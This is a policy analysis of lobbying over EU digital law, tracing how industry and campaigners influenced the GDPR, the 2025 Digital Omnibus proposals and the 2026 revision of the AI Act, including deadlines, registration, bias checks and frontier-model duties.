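The GDPR is useful for comparing lobbying before and after a law's adoption, because lobby papers are available from both the negotiations that produced it, between 2012 and 2016, and the revision the Commission proposed in November 2025. The GDPR controls what companies and public bodies may do with personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. It replaced a 1995 directive, has applied since 25 May 2018, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

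### Copied amendments

In 2013 a group of activists, including the Austrian Max Schrems, launched LobbyPlag, a website that compared leaked lobby papers with amendments proposed by members of Parliament. Hildén (2019), in *The Politics of Datafication*, reviews its results and adds his own test. LobbyPlag rated more than 3,100 amendments by their effect on privacy, classifying 1,263 (40%) as weakening the proposal, 943 (30%) as strengthening it, and the rest as neutral.

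The activists also searched the amendments for wording shared with 76 leaked papers. Five members from two committees had proposed a definition of "pseudonymous data" identical to one from AmCham, which represents American companies in Brussels. Pseudonymous data are records in which a code replaces a person's name. Hildén considers the definition a textbook attempt to open a loophole. It would have been a step towards lighter duties on such records, although someone with enough other information can often identify the people they describe.

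Members on the left also copied text, from the digital rights groups EDRi and Bits of Freedom. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, asked whether copying is bad only when a large company wrote the text. She argued that a list of copied amendments explains little unless someone works out what each one would do and why the lobbyist wanted it.

Copying by individual members also doesn't show that the wording became law. Hildén ran plagiarism software on everything that Parliament as a whole had added to the Commission's proposal, looking for shared phrases of at least six words. The closest match was EDRi's paper, at 16%. AmCham's paper reached 12%, but many of its matches were phrases the Commission had already used, and when he read the matches, only one passage looked copied.

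The software cannot detect deletions, which is a serious limitation. For example, the Commission had proposed that consent should not count where one side has much more power than the other, as an employer has over an employee. Parliament deleted this provision, as AmCham, Insurance Europe and the consumer lenders' association Eurofinas had asked.

### Why firms took different sides

Businesses lobbied on both sides of the GDPR. *Choosing lobbying sides* (Atikcan and Chalmers, 2019) found that a firm's main economic sector was the most important factor in which side it took. Finance and retail firms faced unusual costs and had reason to oppose the regulation. A larger and more varied group of firms, with more lobbying power, supported it.

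LobbyPlag's results fit the first part of this. Hildén lists nine organisations whose wording influenced members' amendments. Three represented lenders or credit agencies, and two were the online retailers Amazon and eBay.

The second part is harder to reconcile with his thesis, in which most business groups wanted weaker rules than campaigners did. Firms may have supported a single EU law while opposing many of its duties. For example, the most popular proposal was to let a company that operates in several countries deal mainly with one national authority. Telecoms companies strongly supported applying the law to firms outside the EU because they compete with American technology companies.

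In *Shifting battlegrounds* (2026), Ocelík, Kolk and Irion studied what firms argued about in two GDPR consultations. They obtained every lobby document from the consultations through a freedom of information request and ran a topic model, which finds themes by detecting words that tend to occur together. Firms first tried to influence what the law would include, and then engaged with the more specific interests of other groups. The Commission held its two main consultations in 2009 and 2011. If the study covers these two, firms had already moved from arguing about the law's scope to narrower conflicts before Parliament received a proposal.

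### Who got what in 2016

Business groups dominated those consultations, but Hildén finds that the Commission's 2012 draft was closer to the position of civil society. One example is the "right to be forgotten", which lets people have their data erased. The European consumer organisation BEUC raised it in 2009. More than 100 groups commented on it in 2011, often negatively, but it became Article 17 of the law. In *Interest group lobbying in the European Union*, Christou and Rashid (2021) attribute the wins and losses on this right to the attention it attracted, the conflict over it, its politicisation within the institutions, and an alliance of "strange bedfellows".

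Public attention also changed Parliament's position. Members had been weakening the draft until June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was conducting mass surveillance using data held by American technology companies. Hildén argues, in line with the earlier studies he reviews, that the revelations allowed privacy advocates to push for stronger rules, partly because members did not want voters to associate them with those companies. The Council was much less affected, which fits Culpepper's argument that business has more influence when the public is paying less attention.

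Hildén traced several demands through the successive texts:

| Demand | Main supporters | Commission | Parliament | Council | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-protecting settings by default | BEUC, data protection authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duties that depend on the level of risk | AmCham, privacy officers' forum EPOF | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Unambiguous" instead of "explicit" consent | Microsoft, AmCham | No | No | Yes | Yes |
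| Separate category for pseudonymous data | AmCham, Yahoo | No | Yes | No | No |
| A say for employees | Trade unions | No | Yes | No | Left to member states |

Where Parliament and the Council disagreed, the Council's version usually won, so Hildén concludes that business interests prevailed in many instances. This conclusion depends on comparing the law with the Commission's draft. Even by that comparison, firms did not win on everything, since the maximum fine rose from 2% of turnover in the draft to 4% in the final law. Compared with the 1995 directive, which would have stayed in force without a new law, the GDPR gave people new rights and let regulators impose much larger fines. Measured from this reversion point, as Dür and colleagues do, many firms lost. The two findings are compatible because lobbying reduced a loss that firms could not prevent.

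### Between adoption and revision, 2018 to 2024

The GDPR's review clause requires the Commission to evaluate the law every four years. The Commission did so in 2020 and 2024 but used neither evaluation to reopen the main duties. Disputes moved to regulators and courts instead. On the day the law began to apply, Schrems's new organisation, noyb, and other groups complained to four national authorities that companies were forcing people to consent. The French authority later fined Google €50 million, about four hours of its revenue by commentators' calculations.

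Enforcement was patchy, but it made some duties more demanding. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice restricted lenders' use of automated credit scores, and drivers for Uber and Ola won a case in Amsterdam over access to their work data. In 2024 the Italian authority fined a subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo €5 million for automatically assigning work to couriers and dismissing them. The Commission's 2025 proposal would loosen the provisions applied in all three decisions.

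Firms could also gain from delaying new rules. A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for most cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's device. A court document quoted Google as saying it had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" the directive's replacement, working with other companies. Firms can also fail to comply with the GDPR. According to noyb, companies do not properly answer 90% of requests from people who want to see their data, though noyb has an interest in showing that enforcement is weak.

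In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, advised that developers could sometimes train AI models on personal data without consent. This gave technology companies part of what they wanted, but the opinion was not binding. The trade association CCIA, whose members include large American technology companies, wanted more certainty, so its members still had reason to seek a change in the law.

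### The proposed changes

The Commission estimated that the Digital Omnibus would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Omnibus amends the AI Act and also covers data, privacy and cybersecurity. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) goes through its provisions.

The Commission wants the definition of personal data to depend on who holds the information. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to a research company. If the company has no reasonable means of identifying the patients, the records would not be personal data in its hands, and most of the GDPR would not apply to it. This would hold even if a firm that might later receive the records could identify the patients.

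A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on "legitimate interest" to develop and operate AI systems. This existing legal ground lets a company use personal data without consent if its interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned, who can object. The 2012 draft kept legitimate interest from the old directive, and privacy advocates hardly questioned it at the time. The omnibus would also allow some sensitive data, such as information about health or political beliefs, in training sets. Companies would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they find, unless removal takes disproportionate effort.

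Anyone can currently ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds on them. The Commission would let organisations refuse or charge for requests from people who "abuse" this right for purposes other than protecting their data. That might include an employee who wants evidence for a dispute over dismissal. The organisation would still bear the burden of proof, but it would only need reasonable grounds to believe that a request is excessive.

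The GDPR now bars fully automated decisions that have serious effects, with a few exceptions, including decisions necessary for a contract. The Commission's proposal would replace this ban with a list of permitted cases. It would also state that an automated decision can be "necessary" even if a human could have made it, which would make it easier for a bank to justify automated refusals of credit.

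The cookie proposals would loosen some rules and tighten others. Websites could measure their own audience without asking for consent. But users could refuse tracking with one click, and websites could not ask them again for six months. Browsers could also send the refusal automatically to every site except those of media companies.

### Comparing the proposal with lobby papers

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) is the fullest text comparison of the omnibus so far. The two campaign groups selected eight proposed changes and set them beside passages of lobbying material from consultation responses, the German lobby register, and letters and papers that companies or associations had sent to officials. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that, in this comparison,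 seven of the eight changes closely match the positions of large technology companies.

Three of the eight changes concern the AI Act, and the count for the five on data and privacy is four. The exception is automated decisions, where Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl think lobbying by insurers was decisive. Insurance Europe had asked the Commission to treat the rule as a right that individuals can invoke, not as a general ban.

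The proposed changes match industry's requests most closely on AI training. CCIA and DigitalEurope, another trade association whose members include the largest technology companies, asked the Commission to reinforce legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training, and Article 88c would do so. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl write that almost every technology company and association lobbied on this point.

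The match is much weaker on access requests. Google wanted companies to be allowed to refuse requests that would take disproportionate effort, given the cost and scale of the work, whereas the Commission's text concerns the requester's motive. The German government had also lobbied to restrict these requests, so the Commission may have taken the idea from Germany, whether or not technology companies had influenced the German position.

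The cookie changes only partly match what companies suggested. Google and Microsoft had both suggested moving the cookie rule into the GDPR and allowing more uses without consent, and the Commission did some of this. But its proposal for automatic refusals could cost the advertising industry a great deal, and the quoted papers contain no request for it.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against the omnibus, printed the matching passages, so readers can judge the similarity. But quoting only the demands that match does not show how many the Commission ignored. A stronger test would have taken every demand in a fixed set of papers, from campaigners as well as companies, and had people who did not know who wrote each demand compare it with the proposal.

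Few of the companies have answered in public. Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, a page that collects replies to such allegations, lists no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft, and CCIA declined to comment. Apple, TikTok, Snap and several associations rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims, but they were responding to a different report, about a planned law on addictive features in social media. Of those that replied, the Centre had also asked only DigitalEurope about the omnibus. If an organisation commented on both reports, the Centre published a single joint response.

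### Similar wording and a court ruling

The definition of personal data shows how a close match between a lobbying request and the Commission's text can mislead. DigitalEurope had asked the Commission to clarify that pseudonymised data are not personal data when the recipient cannot reasonably identify anyone, and the Commission's text is very similar. AmCham had wanted lighter treatment of such data as early as 2013. Someone who read only these documents would probably conclude that the industry had finally got its way.

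But on 4 September 2025, eleven weeks before the Commission published its proposal, the Court of Justice ruled on the same question. In *EDPS v SRB*, a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, it held that pseudonymised data need not be treated as personal data "in all cases and for every person". Rijo describes the proposed definition as codifying this ruling. The definition could therefore have been much the same without DigitalEurope's paper.

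The ruling does not exclude lobbying as a cause either. Courts and regulators have to follow the ruling even if it is not written into the GDPR, so industry pressure may explain why the Commission chose to add it. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", which suggests that the Commission went further than the court. The sentence about later recipients may go beyond the ruling, but DigitalEurope does not ask for it in the quoted passage.

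Process tracing could distinguish between these explanations. If the Commission's internal drafts contained the new definition before September 2025, the ruling did not prompt it. If the definition first appeared after the ruling, in a note from the Commission's lawyers, the lobby papers probably mattered less.

### What the governments accepted

On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they had opposed the proposed new definition since February. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had also criticised it in a joint opinion.

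This is some of the best evidence for policy feedback in the EU cases. The GDPR turned an advisory group of national regulators into the Board and gave it binding powers, and the Board then helped defend the GDPR. But as with DigitalEurope, the governments' agreement with the regulators does not prove that the regulators changed any government's mind.

The governments moved much closer to industry on AI training. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* that they would let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right to object. They would also allow sensitive data in training, with new safeguards. New rules on pseudonymisation are meant to make training easier, and the Board would help ensure that companies apply the technique consistently. Part of the dispute over pseudonymised data would then continue in the Board's guidance, which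 gets less attention than a change to the definition.

Measured against the existing law, technology companies have therefore gained on training and gained nothing on the definition.

The governments also rejected the automatic refusal of cookies. They would keep the ePrivacy rules and add more exemptions from the consent requirement. Germany and France had warned that the Commission's plan could harm the European economy, and Rudl's outlet, netzpolitik.org, had reported in the summer that Google also wanted to keep the cookie banner. Advertisers would be better off than under either the existing law or the Commission's proposal.

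Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but not necessarily because they wanted stronger privacy. Germany objected to making websites wait four months before asking about cookies again, and preferred three. It had also wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes beforehand. The Jacques Delors Centre had made a similar complaint and doubted that European companies would gain most, since large foreign companies dominate the market.

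### More than a thousand amendments in Parliament

Parliament had not settled its position by early December 2026. In October, noyb published grades for the amendments members had proposed on the GDPR and ePrivacy. Schrems, who chairs noyb, has therefore been involved in grading amendments at both stages. noyb's *Ranking* reports that the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, did most to weaken privacy, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left had positive scores overall.

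GDPR-OMNIBUS's results website, *Data Privacy Ranking*, scores each political group by subtracting the number of its amendments that weaken privacy from the number that strengthen it. The EPP scored −224, with 24 amendments that strengthened privacy and 248 that weakened it. The conservative ECR group scored −64 and the Greens +17. Renew, the liberal group, scored zero, although it includes five of the ten members who pushed back most against the Commission's proposals.

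Added together, the groups' figures allow a rough comparison with LobbyPlag:

| | Weaken privacy | Neither | Strengthen privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original law (LobbyPlag, 3,159 amendments) | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Revision (noyb, 1,196 amendments) | 40% | 44% | 17% |

The share of amendments that weakened privacy is the same, but the share that strengthened it is much lower in the revision. This may be because Parliament is less privacy-minded. It may also be because members who want to defend the existing law can propose deleting the Commission's changes, and noyb ranks these proposals separately. The grading is also noyb's own, the two teams may have used different thresholds, and an amendment signed by several groups may count more than once.

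Meanwhile, technology companies were lobbying Parliament heavily. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 38 meetings between Meta and members from the ECR and two groups further to the right since the 2024 election, up from one in the previous term. The increase is probably real but overstated, because all members have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists since late 2023, while before that the rule applied mainly to those in charge of a file. The three groups also have more seats now.

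### The state of negotiations

Parliament expects to agree its position on the data proposals in February 2027, and trilogues can begin only after that. The AI half of the package is already law. Policy feedback theory predicts such a difference. The high-risk duties in the AI Act had not yet applied to anyone, while the GDPR had been in force for years and had regulators, specialised campaigners and court rulings behind it. But the AI half was also shorter, and the approaching start of those duties gave it a deadline. The data proposals have no such deadline, so legislators who dislike them can keep the existing GDPR for as long as the talks take.

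The delay has also given critics time to study provisions that had received less attention than the definition. Turki (2026) reported on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page on 17 November that a European Trade Union Institute study had concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers had used access requests to defend their rights at work. Parliament can still ask for an impact assessment of the most important amendments, as the Jacques Delors Centre suggested.

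## The first revision of the EU AI Act

Unlike the REACH and GDPR revisions, the first revision of the AI Act is complete, so anyone can compare the final text with firms' requests, the Commission's proposal and the original law.

### From calls for a pause to a proposal

In February 2025, around the time of an AI summit in Paris, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe was "open for AI and for business". The same month, just after the AI Act's first bans began to apply, the Commission promised to reduce the regulatory burden on firms.

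Technology companies spent the year asking for more time, with support from the Trump administration. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote three of the requests. CCIA wanted the EU to wait until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes of practice or standards were available. DigitalEurope wanted at least 12 months between the publication of harmonised standards and the start of the high-risk duties. Meta wanted to pause the whole Act, including its enforcement, while legislators reformed it.

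The firms sent these requests in response to a call for evidence that ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025. By then the Commission had been collecting complaints for five months. It had asked about simplification in three earlier consultations on digital policy, which drew 718 responses, and had discussed the subject with national governments in June and September. The quoted papers are therefore good evidence of what firms wanted but not of when the Commission decided on a delay.

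On 19 November, the European Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin only after it had confirmed that firms had enough support to comply. That support could be harmonised standards, guidelines, or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can write itself. Stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, would then have six months, and AI built into products would have twelve. The duties would start no later than a fixed date for each group, even without the Commission's confirmation. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million.

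### Eight months of negotiation

Twenty-one governments had commented on the Council's second draft by late February 2026, according to a Council paper. In March, two parliamentary committees backed their own version by 101 votes to 9, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament approved it on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

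Mondaq (2026) reports that the negotiators expected a deal in late April but could not agree on Annex I, the AI Act's list of product safety laws. They reached a deal on 7 May. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional governments, adopted its opinion the same day, too late to affect the deal. The date appears in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the resolution that records the final vote.

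That vote, on 16 June, was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen from 89% of participating members to 65%, mostly because many more abstained. Some members may have disliked the negotiators' agreement on machinery, but Parliament did not explain the change when it announced the result. The text entered into force on 27 July.

### What each side asked for and got

The last column of this table follows the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as published in the Official Journal. A dash means that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote no industry demand on that point. Their comparison covers only three changes to the AI Act.

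| Issue | What industry asked for | What the Commission proposed | What Parliament and the Council changed | The law now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk deadlines | Start at least 12 months after standards (DigitalEurope); pause the whole Act (Meta) | Start 6 or 12 months after support is ready, with a latest date | Replaced the moving date with fixed dates | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for products |
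| Registration of systems that providers exempt themselves | Abolish all registration (DigitalEurope); drop it for these systems (Dot Europe) | Drop it for these systems | Restored the duty with a shorter form | Providers must register, with fewer details |
| Machinery | — | Guidelines on overlapping rules | Took machinery out of most of the AI Act | The Commission must add equivalent rules to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
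| Watermarking of AI-generated content | — | Six extra months for systems already on the market | Cut this to four months | Binding since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| AI literacy of staff | — | Governments and the Commission encourage firms to train staff | Put a weaker duty back on firms | Firms must support staff literacy but need not guarantee any level |
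| Sensitive data for bias checks | Allow it for all AI systems and general-purpose models (Google, ITI) | Allow it where "necessary and proportionate" | Required strict necessity and a risk of serious harm | Allowed for all systems and models within those limits |
| AI Office powers | — | Sole oversight of more systems, with details to follow in implementing acts | Wrote most of the powers into the law and added exceptions | The Office can inspect and fine the firms it oversees |
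| "Nudifier" systems | — | Nothing | Added a ban | Banned since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Pause, as part of the whole Act (Meta) | Keep the duties; end formal approval of codes of practice | No substantial change | The duties that began in August 2025 still apply |

The legislators loosened six of the nine items relative to the original Act, strengthened enforcement, added a ban and left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged. The adopted law is stricter than the Commission's proposal on registration, watermarking, literacy, sensitive data and nudifiers, but looser on machinery and slightly looser on the deadlines.

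This fits Dür and colleagues' data, which implied a partial reversal of deregulatory proposals. Firms gained because the Commission wanted change, and Parliament and the Council then took back some of those gains. This is only one case, though, and the nine items differ greatly in importance. The deadlines alone probably matter more to most firms than registration, watermarking and literacy together.

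### A delay that exempts some systems for good

The fixed dates are the latest ones the Commission had proposed. Parliament argued correctly that they would give firms certainty, but they also prevent the duties from starting earlier if standards are ready. DigitalEurope did not get its open-ended formula. Under the fixed date, firms get a full year to prepare for the stand-alone duties only if the standards come out by 2 December 2026.

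The delay lets firms avoid some compliance costs altogether. A system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Postponing the duties also postponed the cut-off for this exemption. Suppose a firm launches a hiring tool in November 2027. Under the original dates, the tool would have had to comply from its launch. Now the firm can keep selling it without complying unless its design changes significantly. A single sale before the deadline is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model.

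Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no final date for systems meant for private users. Developers change software often, so the exemption may not last long in practice, but that depends on what counts as a significant change. The Commission is preparing guidelines on the closely related idea of "substantial modification". These could determine how many systems ever have to comply, though they will probably attract much less attention than the deadlines did.

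The revision also gave governments more time. Each member state had until August 2026 to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which firms test new AI, but legislators extended the deadline to August 2027. The ministers who voted for the delay were easing the burden on their own administrations, many of which had not yet set up the authorities meant to enforce the Act.

### Machinery and other products

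Under the original Act, AI that performs a safety function in a machine would have had to meet the high-risk duties directly. Parliament and the Council moved machinery to a part of Annex I to which most of the Act does not apply. In return, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. If it misses that date, neither the AI Act's high-risk duties nor the replacement requirements will apply to these machines.

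The argument for this is that a manufacturer should not have to comply with two overlapping laws for the same machine, and the regulation requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The risk is that the details now depend on delegated acts, which are adopted through a less visible procedure. Parliament and the Council will have two months to object to each act, or four if either asks for more time.

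In March, Parliament wanted lighter duties for other regulated products too, including medical devices, toys and radio equipment. Instead, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to use its new power to limit duties for such products. Each industry now has a reason to argue that its existing rules are equivalent. Hye Young You's model predicts this kind of firm-by-firm or sector-by-sector lobbying after a vote.

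The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users, improves performance or checks quality for reasons unrelated to safety no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. Some manufacturers will therefore avoid the high-risk duties. The Commission had said that its proposal did not affect which systems the Act covered, but the final law does.

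### Registration, bias checks and the AI Office

The dispute over registration goes back to the original negotiations, when firms won the right to decide for themselves that a system used in a high-risk area, such as hiring, did not pose a significant risk. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, public registration of those systems was meant to compensate for that right. The Commission's proposal would have let firms keep it without having to register the systems. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now called the result the "most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act".

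Parliament and the Council kept registration but deleted the form's summary of the provider's reasons and its list of countries where the system is available. Outsiders can still see that a provider has claimed an exemption but will find it harder to judge whether the claim is justified. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

Google and the American trade association ITI got most of what they wanted on bias checks. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The omnibus extends this to developers and users of other AI systems and models. There is a reasonable case for the change, because a firm cannot easily test whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to which group. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl object that such corrections often fail and give companies a reason to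 collect more intimate data. The final conditions are fairly strict. Firms must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work, keep the sensitive data to themselves, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the most new authority. It alone now oversees most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep control in some areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

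The Commission had wanted to define the AI Office's powers later, through implementing acts, but the legislators wrote most of them into the regulation. This denied firms another chance to influence those powers during comitology, the committee procedure for implementing acts. The Office's officials can enter business premises and copy records, and a firm that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. A single supervisor may still suit large companies better than 27 national ones. The Commission estimated that the wider tasks would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work.

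### The ban and the duties on general-purpose models

The ban on nudifier systems came from Parliament, after what Agence Europe calls the scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. The ban covers realistic sexual images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it designs a system to make such material, or if the system predictably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. People and companies that use a system are liable only if they use it to make such material.

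To win a stricter rule, campaigners were expected to need a scandal and an open proposal that Parliament could amend, and the ban had both. Neither would help them much in winning a requirement to keep better technical documentation.

The legislators did not change the substantive duties on developers of general-purpose models, including the extra duties for models with systemic risk. They did end the formal approval of codes of practice and add a fine for companies that fail to cooperate as required with firms building high-risk systems on their products, which could affect model developers as suppliers. Model developers needed a delay less than other firms did, because their duties had already started and a code of practice gave them a way to comply. Meta had asked for a pause of the whole Act, but the legislators did not pause these duties.

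### The lobbying record

The digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of multinationals, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025. SOMO says the technology companies now spend more than the finance, energy or chemicals sectors.

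These figures show that the industry can afford to keep lobbying on a law for years after its adoption. They do not show how much it spent on the AI omnibus, because the companies were also lobbying on competition, privacy and online content. SOMO also describes less visible spending on think tanks, consultancies and groups that claim to speak for small firms. Several of the groups told SOMO that their funders do not decide their positions.

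Meeting counts, such as Meta's 38 meetings with members of the ECR and groups further to the right, have similar limits. In one week of December 2025, Meta met four such members, and most of the entries for those meetings mentioned the digital omnibus. A few days after the proposal came out, Google joined a dinner in Strasbourg hosted by six French members of the far-right Rassemblement National. But the omnibus also covered the GDPR, and nobody has published what Meta or Google asked for at these meetings. Parliament's March position passed with 89% support, so these members' votes were not decisive.

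National governments have protected their own firms before. SOMO recounts that France, Germany and Italy turned against strict binding rules for models such as GPT after the chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft visited Europe during the original negotiations. France and Germany also had young companies building such models. The three governments did not fully get their way. The Act imposes duties on these models, and legislators left those duties unchanged in 2026. The late dispute over Annex I shows that governments, members of Parliament or both still cared a great deal about how the Act treated manufacturers. Michael McNamara, the Irish liberal who led the work for Parliament's civil liberties committee, said negotiators had agreed to a "limited change" on machinery, which sounds like a concession.

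The Trump administration supported a delay, but its effect is hard to measure. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl treat it as a major cause, and SOMO notes that American trade pressure has made the EU's digital laws more politically contentious. But SOMO also notes that the EU institutions have so far defended their laws on large platforms, which American companies fought at least as hard as the AI Act. Pressure from Washington is therefore not enough by itself. It may have mattered more for the AI Act because many European politicians already wanted a delay for their own reasons.

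### What campaigners and data protection authorities obtained

Many campaigners failed to persuade legislators to reject the omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported the Center for Democracy and Technology's argument that delaying the high-risk rules would keep dangerous practices, such as emotion recognition, on the market for longer. Legislators did not change the dates of the original bans, so the delay mainly harms people affected by systems that the Act regulates but does not ban.

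Campaigners did better on the smaller points. The registration requirement stayed, firms kept some responsibility for training their staff, and the bias exception became narrower. All three were already in the original Act in some form, so campaigners lost a little compared with the Act but clearly gained compared with the Commission's proposal. The nudifier ban is a gain compared with either.

The EU's two data protection bodies issued their joint opinion on 20 January 2026, two months before Parliament took its position. Parliament then limited the use of sensitive data to what is "strictly necessary". The timing is consistent with the two bodies having influenced Parliament, but the original Act used the same phrase, and members may have wanted to keep the old safeguard. The final law also requires the Commission's rules on sandboxes to cover the role of data protection authorities.

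### Why the deadlines moved

Legislators postponed the Act's high-risk duties largely because the technical standards were late. Without standards, firms would have had to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight with no agreed way to show compliance. Some countries also lacked the authorities and testing bodies the system needed. Legislators gave existing systems a much shorter extension for watermarking, and most other parts of the Act kept their dates.

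But late standards did not force anyone to delay the law, because firms can comply without them and the Commission could have written common specifications. The preamble to the final law says that common specifications and guidance were late too, so the Commission was partly responsible for the problem it used to justify the delay.

SOMO also traces the standards problem to industry. In 2018 the Commission set up an expert group on AI in which 37 of the 56 members represented the technology industry. SOMO argues that the group's influence led the Commission to regulate AI through product law and leave the details to standards bodies that industry dominates. But the EU had regulated products through harmonised standards for decades, and officials could easily have chosen the same model without industry pressure.

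The Commission's focus on competitiveness better explains the rest of the package. Concern about standards could explain a change to the dates, but not the Commission's proposals for lighter paperwork for medium-sized companies, an end to the literacy duty on firms and less registration. The Commission had also announced its simplification programme in February 2025, months before the call for evidence. As with REACH, however, the industry had promoted competitiveness for years. DigitalEurope warned during the original negotiations that the EU would fall behind the United States and China, so lobbying may have been an earlier cause of the Commission's change of priorities.

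Lobbying is most visible in the details of the proposal. The Commission's plan to start the duties for products 12 months after standards or other support were ready looks a lot like DigitalEurope's request. The proposed exemption from registration is almost exactly what Dot Europe wanted, and the wider exception for using sensitive data to address bias closely resembles Google's request. Legislators changed the proposal on these same points, replacing the moving start date, restoring registration and tightening the bias exception.

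Some delay would probably have happened without lobbying, because standards were late and governments were unprepared. Lobbying more plausibly affected the form of the Commission's proposal, and perhaps the length of the delay. Notes from the Commission's meetings with governments in June and September 2025 could help clarify the role of lobbying. If officials were already proposing a postponement in June, the autumn submissions did not cause it, although earlier lobbying still could have. If governments suggested the postponement first, the next step would be to find out which companies had spoken to them.

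### Gutted, cosmetic or too small

Critics who think the omnibus severely weakens the AI Act have called it an unprecedented attack on digital rights, and Parliament's Social Democrats called the wider package unacceptable deregulation. Both were reacting to the Commission's proposal, and their complaint about registration, for instance, mostly no longer applies. Their strongest remaining argument is that the delay leaves people without the Act's protections when they apply for jobs or deal with the police, and lets some systems avoid the duties even after it ends.

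Others see the changes as largely cosmetic. The Act still has the same risk categories, and companies with high-risk systems will eventually have to meet nearly the same requirements. McNamara said in *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament's announcement of the final vote, that the omnibus preserved "the AI Act's architecture". This is a fair description of most of the text, but it is less convincing for makers of machinery, who now fall under a different law, or for anyone whose system reaches the market before the new deadlines.

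Arba Kokalari, the Swedish conservative who led the work for the internal market committee, described the same law as "pressing the pause button". She and McNamara had reason to stress different parts of the deal to their own supporters, but their descriptions are compatible, because a pause can be the most valuable gain for a law's opponents even if it leaves the law's structure intact.

Much of the industry thinks the changes are too small. Technology lobbyists called for further cuts to the AI Act soon after the proposal, and Meta had wanted a pause so that legislators could make larger reforms. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with funding from large technology companies, had claimed that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The Commission estimates that its changes would save about 1% of that. The two figures measure different things, and the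 think tank made its estimate before the Act was final, but a company that believed the larger figure would have little reason to stop lobbying.

The new schedule gives firms another opening. The legislators postponed the high-risk deadlines but kept the Act's first broad evaluation on 2 August 2028. Under the original schedule, the Commission would have had two years of experience with stand-alone systems by then, and one year with products. It will now have eight months with stand-alone systems, and the product duties will start that day. Regulators will have had little time to find out whether the duties prevent any harm.

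## Changes to duties on frontier AI developers

The EU's 2026 revision left the duties on developers of the most capable models almost unchanged, but the Commission can still alter parts of them without new legislation. In the United States, the states have written the frontier AI rules so far. New York rewrote its law before it took effect, and OpenAI has asked California to make its law stricter.

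### The EU duties and the compute threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the main risks as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

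The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The California and New York laws set their thresholds at 10²⁶, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's extra duties but not under either state's. The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, without a vote of approval from Parliament or the Council. If it raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the presumption would no longer cover that model.

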